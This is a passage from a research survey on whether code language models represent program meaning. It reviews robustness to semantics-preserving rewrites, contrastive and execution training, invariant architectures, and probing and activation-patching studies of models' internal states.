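UniXcoder's results are another reason for caution. It was pretrained to match related versions of code, and it was the steadiest small detector in the study by Li, Qi and colleagues. But in this one, it lost the most accuracy of the six models on CodeXGLUE, 4.3 points on average, and an added comment hurt it far more than it hurt the others. The two studies trained it on different data, but its steadiness evidently did not extend to every harmless edit.

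The researchers then tested the opposite ability. They collected 13,100 vulnerable C functions and the patched version of each, which often differs by only a small edit. Detectors with ordinary training averaged 43.4% on these pairs, while a detector that gave both functions in every pair the same label would score 50%. CodeBERT scored 29.4%, so in at least 41% of pairs it cleared the vulnerable function and flagged the patched one. It must have separated the two groups by some feature other than the vulnerability, perhaps formatting, since the patched functions were collected in a separate round.

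Training on the pairs raised the average to 59.8%, but those detectors then scored only 55.9% on the standard test. Mislabelled data accounts for some of the low scores. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled vulnerable and found no vulnerability in 23. At that rate, even a perfect detector would score no more than about 88% on the pairs, which is still far above what the detectors scored.

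### Pulling equivalent programs together

Contrastive training needs no labels. A network turns each program into a list of numbers, called a vector, and learns to give equivalent programs similar vectors. Jain, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Code Representation Learning*, did this with 1.8 million JavaScript methods, using compiler tools to rename variables, remove or add dead code, fold constants and so on. Their method, ContraCode, minimises

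loss = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/t) / ( exp(q·k⁺/t) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/t) ) ]

where q is the vector of one version of a program, k⁺ is the vector of another version, and each k⁻ belongs to a different program. The product q·k is larger when two vectors are more alike, and t controls how sharply differences count.

The fraction works like the probability of picking the true partner from a set of candidates. Suppose the partner's term is 8 and two other programs have terms of 1. The fraction is 8/10 and the loss is 0.22. If a renaming moved the vector so far that the partner's term also fell to 1, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. Without the other programs, the network could reach a perfect score by giving every program the same vector. ContraCode included more than 100,000 other programs in each comparison.

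Jain and colleagues tested the vectors on 274 programs that people had written to solve 33 coding problems. The score is the chance that two programs for the same problem have more similar vectors than two programs for different problems, so guessing gives 50%. For the last two columns, they also rewrote one program in each pair, choosing the most damaging of 4 or 16 versions.

| Method | As people wrote them | Worst of 4 versions | Worst of 16 versions |
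|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the text | 69.6% | 31.6% | 12.1% |
| Untrained network | 72.3% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| Trained to fill in hidden words | 74.0% | 25.8% | 4.5% |
| Contrastive training | 75.7% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| Both kinds of training | 79.4% | 37.8% | 10.1% |

Contrastive training did much better than filling in hidden words on programs that the rewriting tools had changed, but those same tools had produced its training data. The first column is a better test of transfer, because two people's solutions differ in ways that none of these tools would produce. There, contrastive training beat filling in hidden words by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 on each score. It beat an untrained network by only 3.4 points.

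Oddly, the network in the last row, which had both kinds of training, was the best at recognising solutions to the same problem but lost nearly all of its resistance to rewrites. A network can evidently be good at recognising what programs do without being resistant to a set of rewrites.

ContraCode's training task also rarely required fine distinctions. The network had to pick out a program's matching version from among other people's methods, which it could usually reject without detecting a single changed operator. *Towards Learning (Dis)-Similarity of Source Code from Program Contrasts* (2021) generates both a matching version and a "hard negative" for each program, and its loss pushes the program's vector away from the hard negative. This seems a better way to teach the difference between `>` and `>=`, if the hard negatives include such edits.

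### Networks that cannot respond to a rewrite

A designer can also build a network that certain rewrites cannot affect. Pei and colleagues did this for reordered statements with a network called SymC. In the `while` version of `count_above`, the lines `count = 0` and `i = 0` can swap places because neither uses the other's result. A static analysis, which examines code without running it, records such dependencies as a graph. Most language models use a statement's position in the text, but SymC uses distances in this graph, which stay the same when two independent lines are swapped.

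Inside the network, the two lines' vectors therefore swap places but don't otherwise change, which makes these layers equivariant. A final step averages all the vectors, and because an average doesn't depend on order, the answer is invariant.

On naming functions, SymC's flip rate after reordering was 0%, compared with 14% for the code model WizardCoder, 18% for Code Llama and 43% for GPT-4. SymC also named functions better, with an F1 score of 36.3 against 33.9 for WizardCoder, the next best. However, its flip rate is zero because of constraints built into its design. Pei and colleagues say these hold "regardless of training", so a copy of SymC with random weights would also have a flip rate of zero.

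The researchers also tested SymC on rewrites that its design doesn't cover, such as renaming variables and converting loops. SymC scored 30.8% higher than code2seq, 16.1% higher than GPT-4 and 1.6% higher than WizardCoder, but Code Llama beat it by 10%. The researchers attribute Code Llama's lead to its training on ordinary text, which helps with choosing names. These figures compare scores after rewriting, not how far each score fell. Since SymC was already ahead on the original code, they don't show that its built-in resistance carried over to these rewrites.

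The approach can't easily cover every rewrite because its mathematics requires each one to have an inverse. Another reordering can always undo a reordering, but deleting dead code has no inverse because the shortened program doesn't show what was removed. The graph also treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so some swaps that preserve the program's behaviour can still change the network's output.

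### Removing the differences first

Normalisation, which converts every program to a standard form before it reaches the model, is simpler still. Replacing every identifier with `v1`, `v2` and so on stops renaming from affecting any model's output, without any training. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that such preprocessing would easily handle some of their rewrites, but they were using the rewrites to find out what training teaches.

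Compilers can remove differences other than names, including some dead code and constant calculations, but no tool can remove them all. A perfect normaliser would give two programs the same form exactly when they are equivalent, so comparing the forms would decide equivalence, and Rice's theorem rules that out. Normalising names also discards any information they held, which matters for writing summaries and finding some bugs.

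Language models can learn to normalise code. In *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, Feng and Saha (2025) trained three models to turn deliberately obscured C code back into the original. They started from 170 programs and applied four rewrites, including control-flow flattening. Some versions of the models also received output from KLEE, a tool that works out which inputs lead down each path of a program. This output consistently helped the models produce code that compiled and behaved correctly. But the researchers ran KLEE on the original programs, which someone trying to recover them would not have. Each model also seems to have been trained and tested on the same kind of rewrite, so the study doesn't show how well the models would handle a new kind.

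A model may ignore renaming because of preprocessing, the network's design or learning. The source doesn't matter to someone who only needs a tool that ignores renaming, but only learned invariance can be evidence of what the model has learned. Even then, the network may have learned to do little more than a renaming tool does in a few lines of code. Invariance is better evidence of understanding when the rewrites go beyond what the preprocessing, the design and the training examples already cover.

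### Training on what happens when code runs

The remedies so far teach or force a model to treat different versions of the same program alike, whereas execution training teaches it what the code does at each step. *SemCoder* (2024) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter code model on programs and written accounts of how they run. GPT-4o-mini wrote these accounts, called "monologues", some of which trace the execution forwards and others backwards.

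Meta's Code World Model learned from recorded runs of Python programs, in which each executed line is followed by the state of every variable. For `count_above` with the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 5, such a record would begin roughly like this:

| Line executed | What changes |
|---|---|
| `count = 0` | `count` becomes 0 |
| `for value in values:` | `value` becomes 3 |
| `if value > limit:` | nothing |
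| `for value in values:` | `value` becomes 8 |
| `if value > limit:` | nothing |
| `count += 1` | `count` becomes 1 |

The model learns to predict both columns. At each step it must work out which line runs next and what that line does.

Training on execution should carry over to new rewrites, because a restated loop or a swapped branch still consists of ordinary statements. A model that predicts every step correctly will reach the right output whichever version it is given. But a rewrite can also make the run longer, which gives the model more steps to get right.

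Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, examined the errors of Meta's model, which predicted 85.0% of *CRUXEval* outputs correctly. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. To find out why, Rahmani tested the model on simple functions nested up to five deep. With numbers, lists and other non-string types, the model got all 70 test cases right. With strings, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five.

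The model handled the string functions correctly about 95% of the time on their own. If errors were independent, five in a row should succeed about 79% of the time, so nesting must have caused some extra difficulty. Rahmani attributes this difficulty to tokenization. The separator `-.` is one token by itself, but in the string `a-.-.b` the same characters fall into different tokens, and the model failed to split the string there. A model could have learned what splitting does and still make this mistake, because it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

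Long runs caused a different problem. The model could still work out what each assignment did, but it failed to keep track of which line came next. In one test, a program repeatedly reassigned five variables, and the model had to report their final values. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani supplied the correct next line at each step, so that the model had to work out only the values, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Its most common error was writing down the wrong next line.

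Rahmani also rewrote the programs that the model had got wrong, splitting nested expressions into separate steps to expose the intermediate values. This raised the *CRUXEval* score from 85.0% to 90.4%. He didn't rewrite the programs the model had got right, so the score could only rise, and we can't tell how many of those correct answers the same rewrites would have spoiled. The experiment therefore helps to locate the model's errors but doesn't measure its robustness.

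Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's five rewrites were a fairer test of SemCoder, which was one of the six small models that kept most of their accuracy. But the models without its execution training were about as steady on average, so the result can't be credited to that training.

### Practising equivalent versions before editing

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SEMREP*, combined training on rewrites with running the code. In the first stage, a language model receives a program and must write an equivalent one. Its reward is

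R = α · (1 if the new program compiles) + β · (1 if it gives the same outputs on the tests),

where α and β set the weight of each part. Exact copies earn nothing, though trivial changes such as renaming a variable are allowed. In the second stage, the model learns to edit programs according to instructions. When it later receives a request, it can first write an equivalent version and then make the requested change to that.

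The researchers compared this with a model that received the same total amount of training, all of it on editing. Both started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The tasks were real editing requests from the EditBench benchmark, and the rewrites changed the code's comments, syntax and layout. "Same result" is the share of tasks that a model still passed, or still failed, after the rewrites.

| Model | Passed, original | Passed, rewritten | Same result |
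|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 50.9% | 47.2% | 76.9% |
| Trained on editing only | 53.7% | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| SemRep | 57.4% | 53.7% | 88.9% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 57.4% | 53.7% | 83.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 108 tasks. If the test was that size, rewriting changed the result on 12 tasks for SemRep and 27 for the model trained only on editing, a difference too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks. The average score does not show this improvement, because SemRep had a net loss of four tasks and the other model a net loss of three. The study's abstract gives the gain in robustness as 6.7%, which matches the comparison with o4-mini.

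The cause of the steadiness is less clear. Writing an equivalent version first could help by turning strange code into familiar code before the edit. On the original EditBench tasks, adding this step to the model trained only on editing raised its score to 56.5%, while adding the training without the step gave 55.6%, a difference of one task. A second benchmark, which tests writing fast programs for graphics processors, gives clearer evidence that the training itself taught something useful. The training alone raised the average rate of correct programs on that benchmark from 12.6% to 25.8%.

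SemRep comes closer than most of these methods to a test on unfamiliar rewrites, because its training didn't use a fixed list of rewrites. But the model may have produced similar rewrites during training, and Li and colleagues don't report holding out any kind. The reward also depends on the available tests, so a rewrite that changes the program's behaviour only on untested inputs would still receive the full reward.

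### Which gains carry over to new rewrites?

None of these methods has clearly passed the test, and the best evidence of transfer is still partial. Training on a mixture of rewrites recovered some of the accuracy that detectors lost on a rewrite left out of the mixture, and contrastive training helped slightly with programs written by different people. SemRep's steadiness may also be partial evidence of transfer. Training on a single rewrite did not transfer. Normalisation and built-in symmetry guarantee steadiness only for the rewrites they cover, and SymC's results on other rewrites were mixed.

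The evidence on adversarial training and execution training has the largest gaps. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested only new combinations of familiar rewrites, and Rahmani rewrote only programs that a model had already failed on. A better experiment would train matched models with and without execution records, then test both on whole families of rewrites that neither had seen. It would also include edits that change behaviour, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and compare the rewritten programs with originals that take equally long to trace.

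The defence based on training data is therefore right that training can remove particular failures, often with little effort. But the evidence does not yet show that removing them teaches a model to work from what programs do. Execution training seems the most promising way to teach this, because the target the model learns to predict changes whenever the program's behaviour changes, whereas a model can learn to ignore a rewrite without learning what any line of the program does.

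## Do models' internal states represent what a program does?

Every test so far has judged a model by its answers, which don't reliably show whether the model represents what a program does. A model may work out the right value partway through its layers but lose it before the last one and answer wrongly. It can also answer correctly without working out the value, by recognising a familiar function and answering from memory. To tell these cases apart, researchers look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

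### Can text alone teach meaning?

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects text to something outside it. On this view, a language model reproduces statistical patterns from its training data, however good its output looks. Code allows an unusually exact test of this claim because a program's meaning is formally defined and a computer can calculate it.

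Code is also a harder case for the argument because a file may contain assertions such as `assert count_above([3, 8], 5) == 1`, which give the value of an expression in the text itself. According to Jin and Rinard, Bender and Koller accepted that programs paired with unit tests could teach meaning, but only to a learner that people had already equipped to interpret the tests. William Merrill and colleagues proved in 2021 that assertions are not always enough to teach meaning when the same expression can have different values in different places, as a variable can. Jin and Rinard reply that the proof rests on strong assumptions, which their own experiment doesn't meet.

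### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of `count`.

1. The researcher runs the model on thousands of programs and saves the activations h from one layer at one point in the text, such as just after `count += 1`.
2. An interpreter runs the same programs and supplies the true value of `count` at that point.
3. The researcher trains a probe on some of the programs to predict the value from h. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where training sets the numbers in W and b, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.
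4. The researcher tests the probe on the remaining programs.

A probe could score highly even if the model does not represent what the program does. The activations also carry information about the text the model has read, so a powerful probe could learn to execute the program itself. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can do very little computation. Researchers can also train a probe on random labels to measure how much it can learn on its own, or compare it with a classifier that sees only the names or the text.

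Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present in the model's activations. To find out whether the model uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations during a run and check whether the output changes.

### A model that writes programs for a robot

Jin and Rinard trained a model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model writes programs that steer a robot called Karel around an 8-by-8 grid. The programs have no loops or conditions and use only five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each of the 500,000 training examples gave five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by a program of six to ten commands that turns each starting grid into its result. The model, a transformer with 350 million parameters, was trained only to predict the next token. By the end of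 training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

While the model wrote, the researchers saved its activations after each command. They trained probes on these activations to predict which way the robot was facing, how far it had moved from its starting square, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The model's training text never described these intermediate states, unlike the records used in execution training. The probes' score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

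For the first half of training the model's output was mostly repetitive, and at one stage it generated nine pick-up commands for every request. Its programs then became more varied, and in the last quarter its accuracy rose from 25% to over 90%. The probes' scores also rose over the second half, and a linear fit to them explained 82% to 90% of the variation in accuracy. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that rise steadily during training will correlate.

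Jin and Rinard's control is more informative. They kept the activations and the programs but changed what the commands mean, then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the changed rules. If the activations recorded only the text, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

| Probe | Original rules | Left and right exchanged | Every command reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
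| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the scores fell, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents the original meanings. The timing is also consistent with this conclusion. While the model was still repeating itself, probes did about as well with left and right exchanged as with the original meanings, and a difference appeared only as the model learned to write correct programs.

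However, reassigning every command also makes the robot harder to follow. Under the original rules the two marker commands neither move it nor turn it, while under the reassigned rules all five commands do one or the other. A probe that was merely interpreting the text would have more to keep track of and would probably score lower. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, but there the best probe lost less than two points. (A small loss is what one would expect if the probe could read the original state and mirror it.)

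Another difficulty is that the prompt contains the resulting grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original rules. If the activations retain those grids, a probe could use them to narrow down the robot's position late in a correct program, but they would help little under changed rules. This would also make the gap grow as more of the programs became correct. The experiment is still evidence against the claim that text teaches a model nothing about execution, but the effect is modest, and the language has no loops or branches, which are much of what makes programs hard to follow.

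### What a variable is for

Vasson and colleagues probed five general models of 2 to 12 billion parameters for the roles of variables in real code, such as accumulating a total. They used software to label the roles in 126,926 files and paired each variable that had a given role with a similar one that lacked it.

The probes had an average precision of 0.90, where uninformative scores would give 0.50. For every role, they beat classifiers given only the variable's name or only the code up to that point, though sometimes only slightly. For variables that hold the best value so far, the classifier given the code reached 0.90 and the probes 0.95. Code for a given role often follows a typical form, so much of this success doesn't require deep analysis of the program.

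Giving the target variable a neutral name had little effect. The researchers measured how often a variable with the role scored higher than one without it. After the renaming, this figure fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, to about 88%, while the figure for the classifier that relied on names fell from 60% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. But the other names and the comments stayed in place, so this is a much milder test than changing every name in a program.

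They also made small edits that remove a role. Changing `total += result` to `total = result`, for example, stops `total` from accumulating anything. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the code classifier. But at the cut-off the researchers had fixed beforehand, the probes still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited variables. The activations evidently respond to the change in behaviour, but they also depend strongly on whether the code looks like a typical accumulator.

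The results depended heavily on where in the statement the researchers applied the probes. At one layer, probes ranked the original above the edit only 50% to 59% of the time at the variable's name, but 79% to 92% of the time at the end of the statement. These models read from left to right, so at the word `total` they haven't yet processed what the program will assign to it. A probe may therefore find nothing only because it was applied too early in the statement.

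Errors in the labels, which software assigned, limit all of these results. When a person checked a deliberately varied sample of 660 variables, the software had found about 68% of the roles the person identified. Language models, not people, reviewed the edits.

### Do equivalent programs look alike inside a model?

If a model represents behaviour, its activations should be more similar for equivalent programs than for programs that differ by one operator. Studies of the earlier pretrained models disagree on whether they are. Naik, Patil and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Semantic Grounding in Language Models of Code with Representational Similarity Analysis*, found that CodeBERT's pretraining captured patterns of form, and that a little further training on tasks involving meaning changed this considerably. *CONCORD* (2023) compared each program with an equivalent version and with a similar-looking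 one that behaved differently. In existing models, the similar-looking program's activations tended to be closer to the original's, even after further training. Ahmed and colleagues, who ran the masked-operator tests, found the opposite, with equivalent pairs closest together. However, they only swapped operands and branches, and these rewrites may be easier to match than the equivalents in *CONCORD*.

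Newer work compares the layers of larger models. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and found that changes to names and syntax altered internal states least in the middle layers. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compared internal states for pairs of programs written in two different languages. Solutions to the same problem had more similar states than unrelated programs did, and this difference was largest from the middle layers onwards.

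These results suggest that early layers follow the text closely and middle layers reflect more of what programs have in common. That need not be behaviour, since two solutions to one problem may also share names, constants and a topic. Yin and colleagues also found that the middle layers held the least detail about a program's syntax tree, and losing detail is enough to make a layer stable under rewrites. The layer might be equally stable when `>` becomes `>=`, which can change what the program does. The evidence would be stronger if the same layer represented equivalent programs similarly and also distinguished programs that differ by one operator.

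The usual measure of similarity can mislead too. Researchers often average the activations over all the tokens in a program and then compare the directions of the two averages, using a number called the cosine, which is 1 when the directions are the same. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) demonstrates the problem with random numbers. Suppose every token's activations consist of a shared vector of length 10 plus random noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 4,096 positions. Averaging over T tokens shrinks the noise, so two unrelated programs of that length have a cosine of roughly

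100 / (100 + 4096/T),

or 0.20 for 10 tokens and 0.96 for 1,000. Dead code makes a program longer and could therefore change the score even if the model had ignored it completely. The study recommends a measure called CKA, which didn't vary with length in its simulation. But CKA needs tokens that correspond between the two programs, and these are hard to find when a rewrite has restructured the code.

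### Changing the activations

Vasson and colleagues also tried to control variable roles while three of their models wrote programs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and picked features associated with particular roles. When they removed such a feature, the role disappeared from the program in 244 of 387 cases, but the new program passed its tests in only 21 of those. Some failures are expected even when the removal works as intended, since a task that needs a running total is hard to solve without an accumulator. But removing these features produced a role change with passing tests only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than removing random features did, and the difference could be due to chance. Adding features had weak effects. A probe can therefore read a role well from activations even when changing those activations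 gives researchers little control over the role.

Interventions have given a clearer picture of how misleading names affect models. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 short Python functions whose names or comments matched the code. They then changed a word in the name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", without changing the code. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters became 20 to 44 percentage points less accurate at predicting the functions' outputs. These drops overstate the effect on ordinary code, because the researchers kept only functions that caused a conflict for at least one of the models.

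They used activation patching to trace the false word's influence. They ran a model on both versions, copied the activations of one token at one layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the first run's answer. A score of 1 means the preference moved all the way. Patching the changed word scored about 1 in the early layers, and patching the last token before the answer scored about 1 in the late layers. Both results are expected, because the early patch is nearly the same as swapping the word itself, and the late patch is nearly the same as swapping the answer.

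In the middle layers, the effect passed through very few other tokens, typically one, with a median score of 0.52 among tokens that scored at least 0.3. In one example, that token was the `0` in the code that tests whether a number is even. So a false word can alter how the model represents the code itself, well before it reaches an answer. In such a case, the model may have no intact, correct representation of the code for the name to override at the end.

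### Answers that form and then get lost

To show that a model has a semantic representation it doesn't use, a researcher needs a case where the model answers wrongly even though the right value can be decoded more accurately from its activations than from the program's text. Copying those activations into a later layer should then correct the answer, and copying in unrelated activations should not.

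Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, come closest to this test. They wrote short Python programs whose answers are single digits. One of them does the same as this function:

```python
def shuffle_up(a, b, times):
    for _ in range(times):
        a, b = b, a + 1
    return a

shuffle_up(3, 4, times=4)
```

The pair (a, b) goes from (3, 4) to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the result is 5. An equivalent version replaces the loop with four copies of the update line.

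At every layer, the researchers tested whether a linear probe could read the right digit from the activations, and whether the model's own remaining layers could produce that digit from the activations without further access to the code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe succeeded first in most cases. When both methods eventually agreed on the right digit, they did so an average of 10.7 layers after the probe's first success. The table shows the outcomes for all programs except the few where the probe never found the answer.

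| Outcome | Loop | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer became usable, final answer right | 35.5% | 28.0% |
| Answer became usable, final answer wrong | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Never usable, later layers favoured a wrong digit | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Never usable, no clear favourite | 23.8% | 34.9% |

The probe found the answer at about the same depth in both versions. Accuracy was lower on the written-out programs mainly because the answer became usable less often. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this difference.

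The cases in the second row are the best candidates for knowledge that a model has and then loses. When Chen and colleagues took the activations from the layer where the answer first became usable and blended them into a slightly later layer, the model gave the right answer in 47.8% of these cases, averaged over six kinds of program. But they had picked that layer because it gave the right digit. If a model's leading answer switches between two digits from layer to layer, this procedure will sometimes select a layer where the right digit leads by chance.

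Copying activations between runs on equivalent programs avoids that problem. The researchers copied the output of one component in two late layers from the run on the loop version into the run on the written-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from an unrelated program corrected none. The loop run evidently contained something specific to the shared computation that the other run lacked. That explains why equivalent programs got different answers, but it isn't evidence that the written-out run already contained the answer and the model didn't use it.

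The average of 10.7 layers is also an uncertain measure of when an answer first appears. Some digits are more common than others in these programs, so a probe that always predicts the same common digit will sometimes be right from the earliest layers. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they required the probe to be right at two or three layers in a row, but such a probe would also pass that check whenever its digit is the answer.

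Still, the study gives less reason to conclude that a model that needs written steps to succeed had no answer before writing them. For short programs with small answers, the model may sometimes have had the answer and then lost it. This doesn't extend to long traces, because nothing in the study shows a model completing hundreds of steps without writing them out.

### Steering attention towards the relevant code

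Rong and colleagues tried to recover lost accuracy without retraining the model. As a model processes each token, its attention mechanism gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. Their method, CodeSteer, first analyses the program and then raises the weights on the parts that matter. For output prediction, it finds those parts by backward slicing, which starts from the printed expression and works back through every statement that could affect it.

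Four models with up to about 16 billion parameters judged whether statements about Java programs' results were true. Combining renaming, dead code, flattening and indirect function calls lowered their accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 64.0% on one set of problems. Steering often restored accuracy to about its level on the original programs, and occasionally raised it above that level.

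This suggests that the models could still carry out the individual operations and that their errors came partly from failing to pick out the relevant code. It doesn't show that their internal states already represented which code was relevant, because the program analysis supplied that information. The steered models also wrote longer and more detailed reasoning, which improves output prediction even without steering. To separate the two effects, one could steer attention towards randomly chosen lines and compare answers of equal length.

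The analysis also has limits. In the version of `count_above` with dead code, the line `count = 0` under `if spare < 0` never runs, but it assigns to the variable that the function returns. A simple backward slice would therefore keep that line and direct the model's attention to it. The model would still have to infer that `spare` is always 10.
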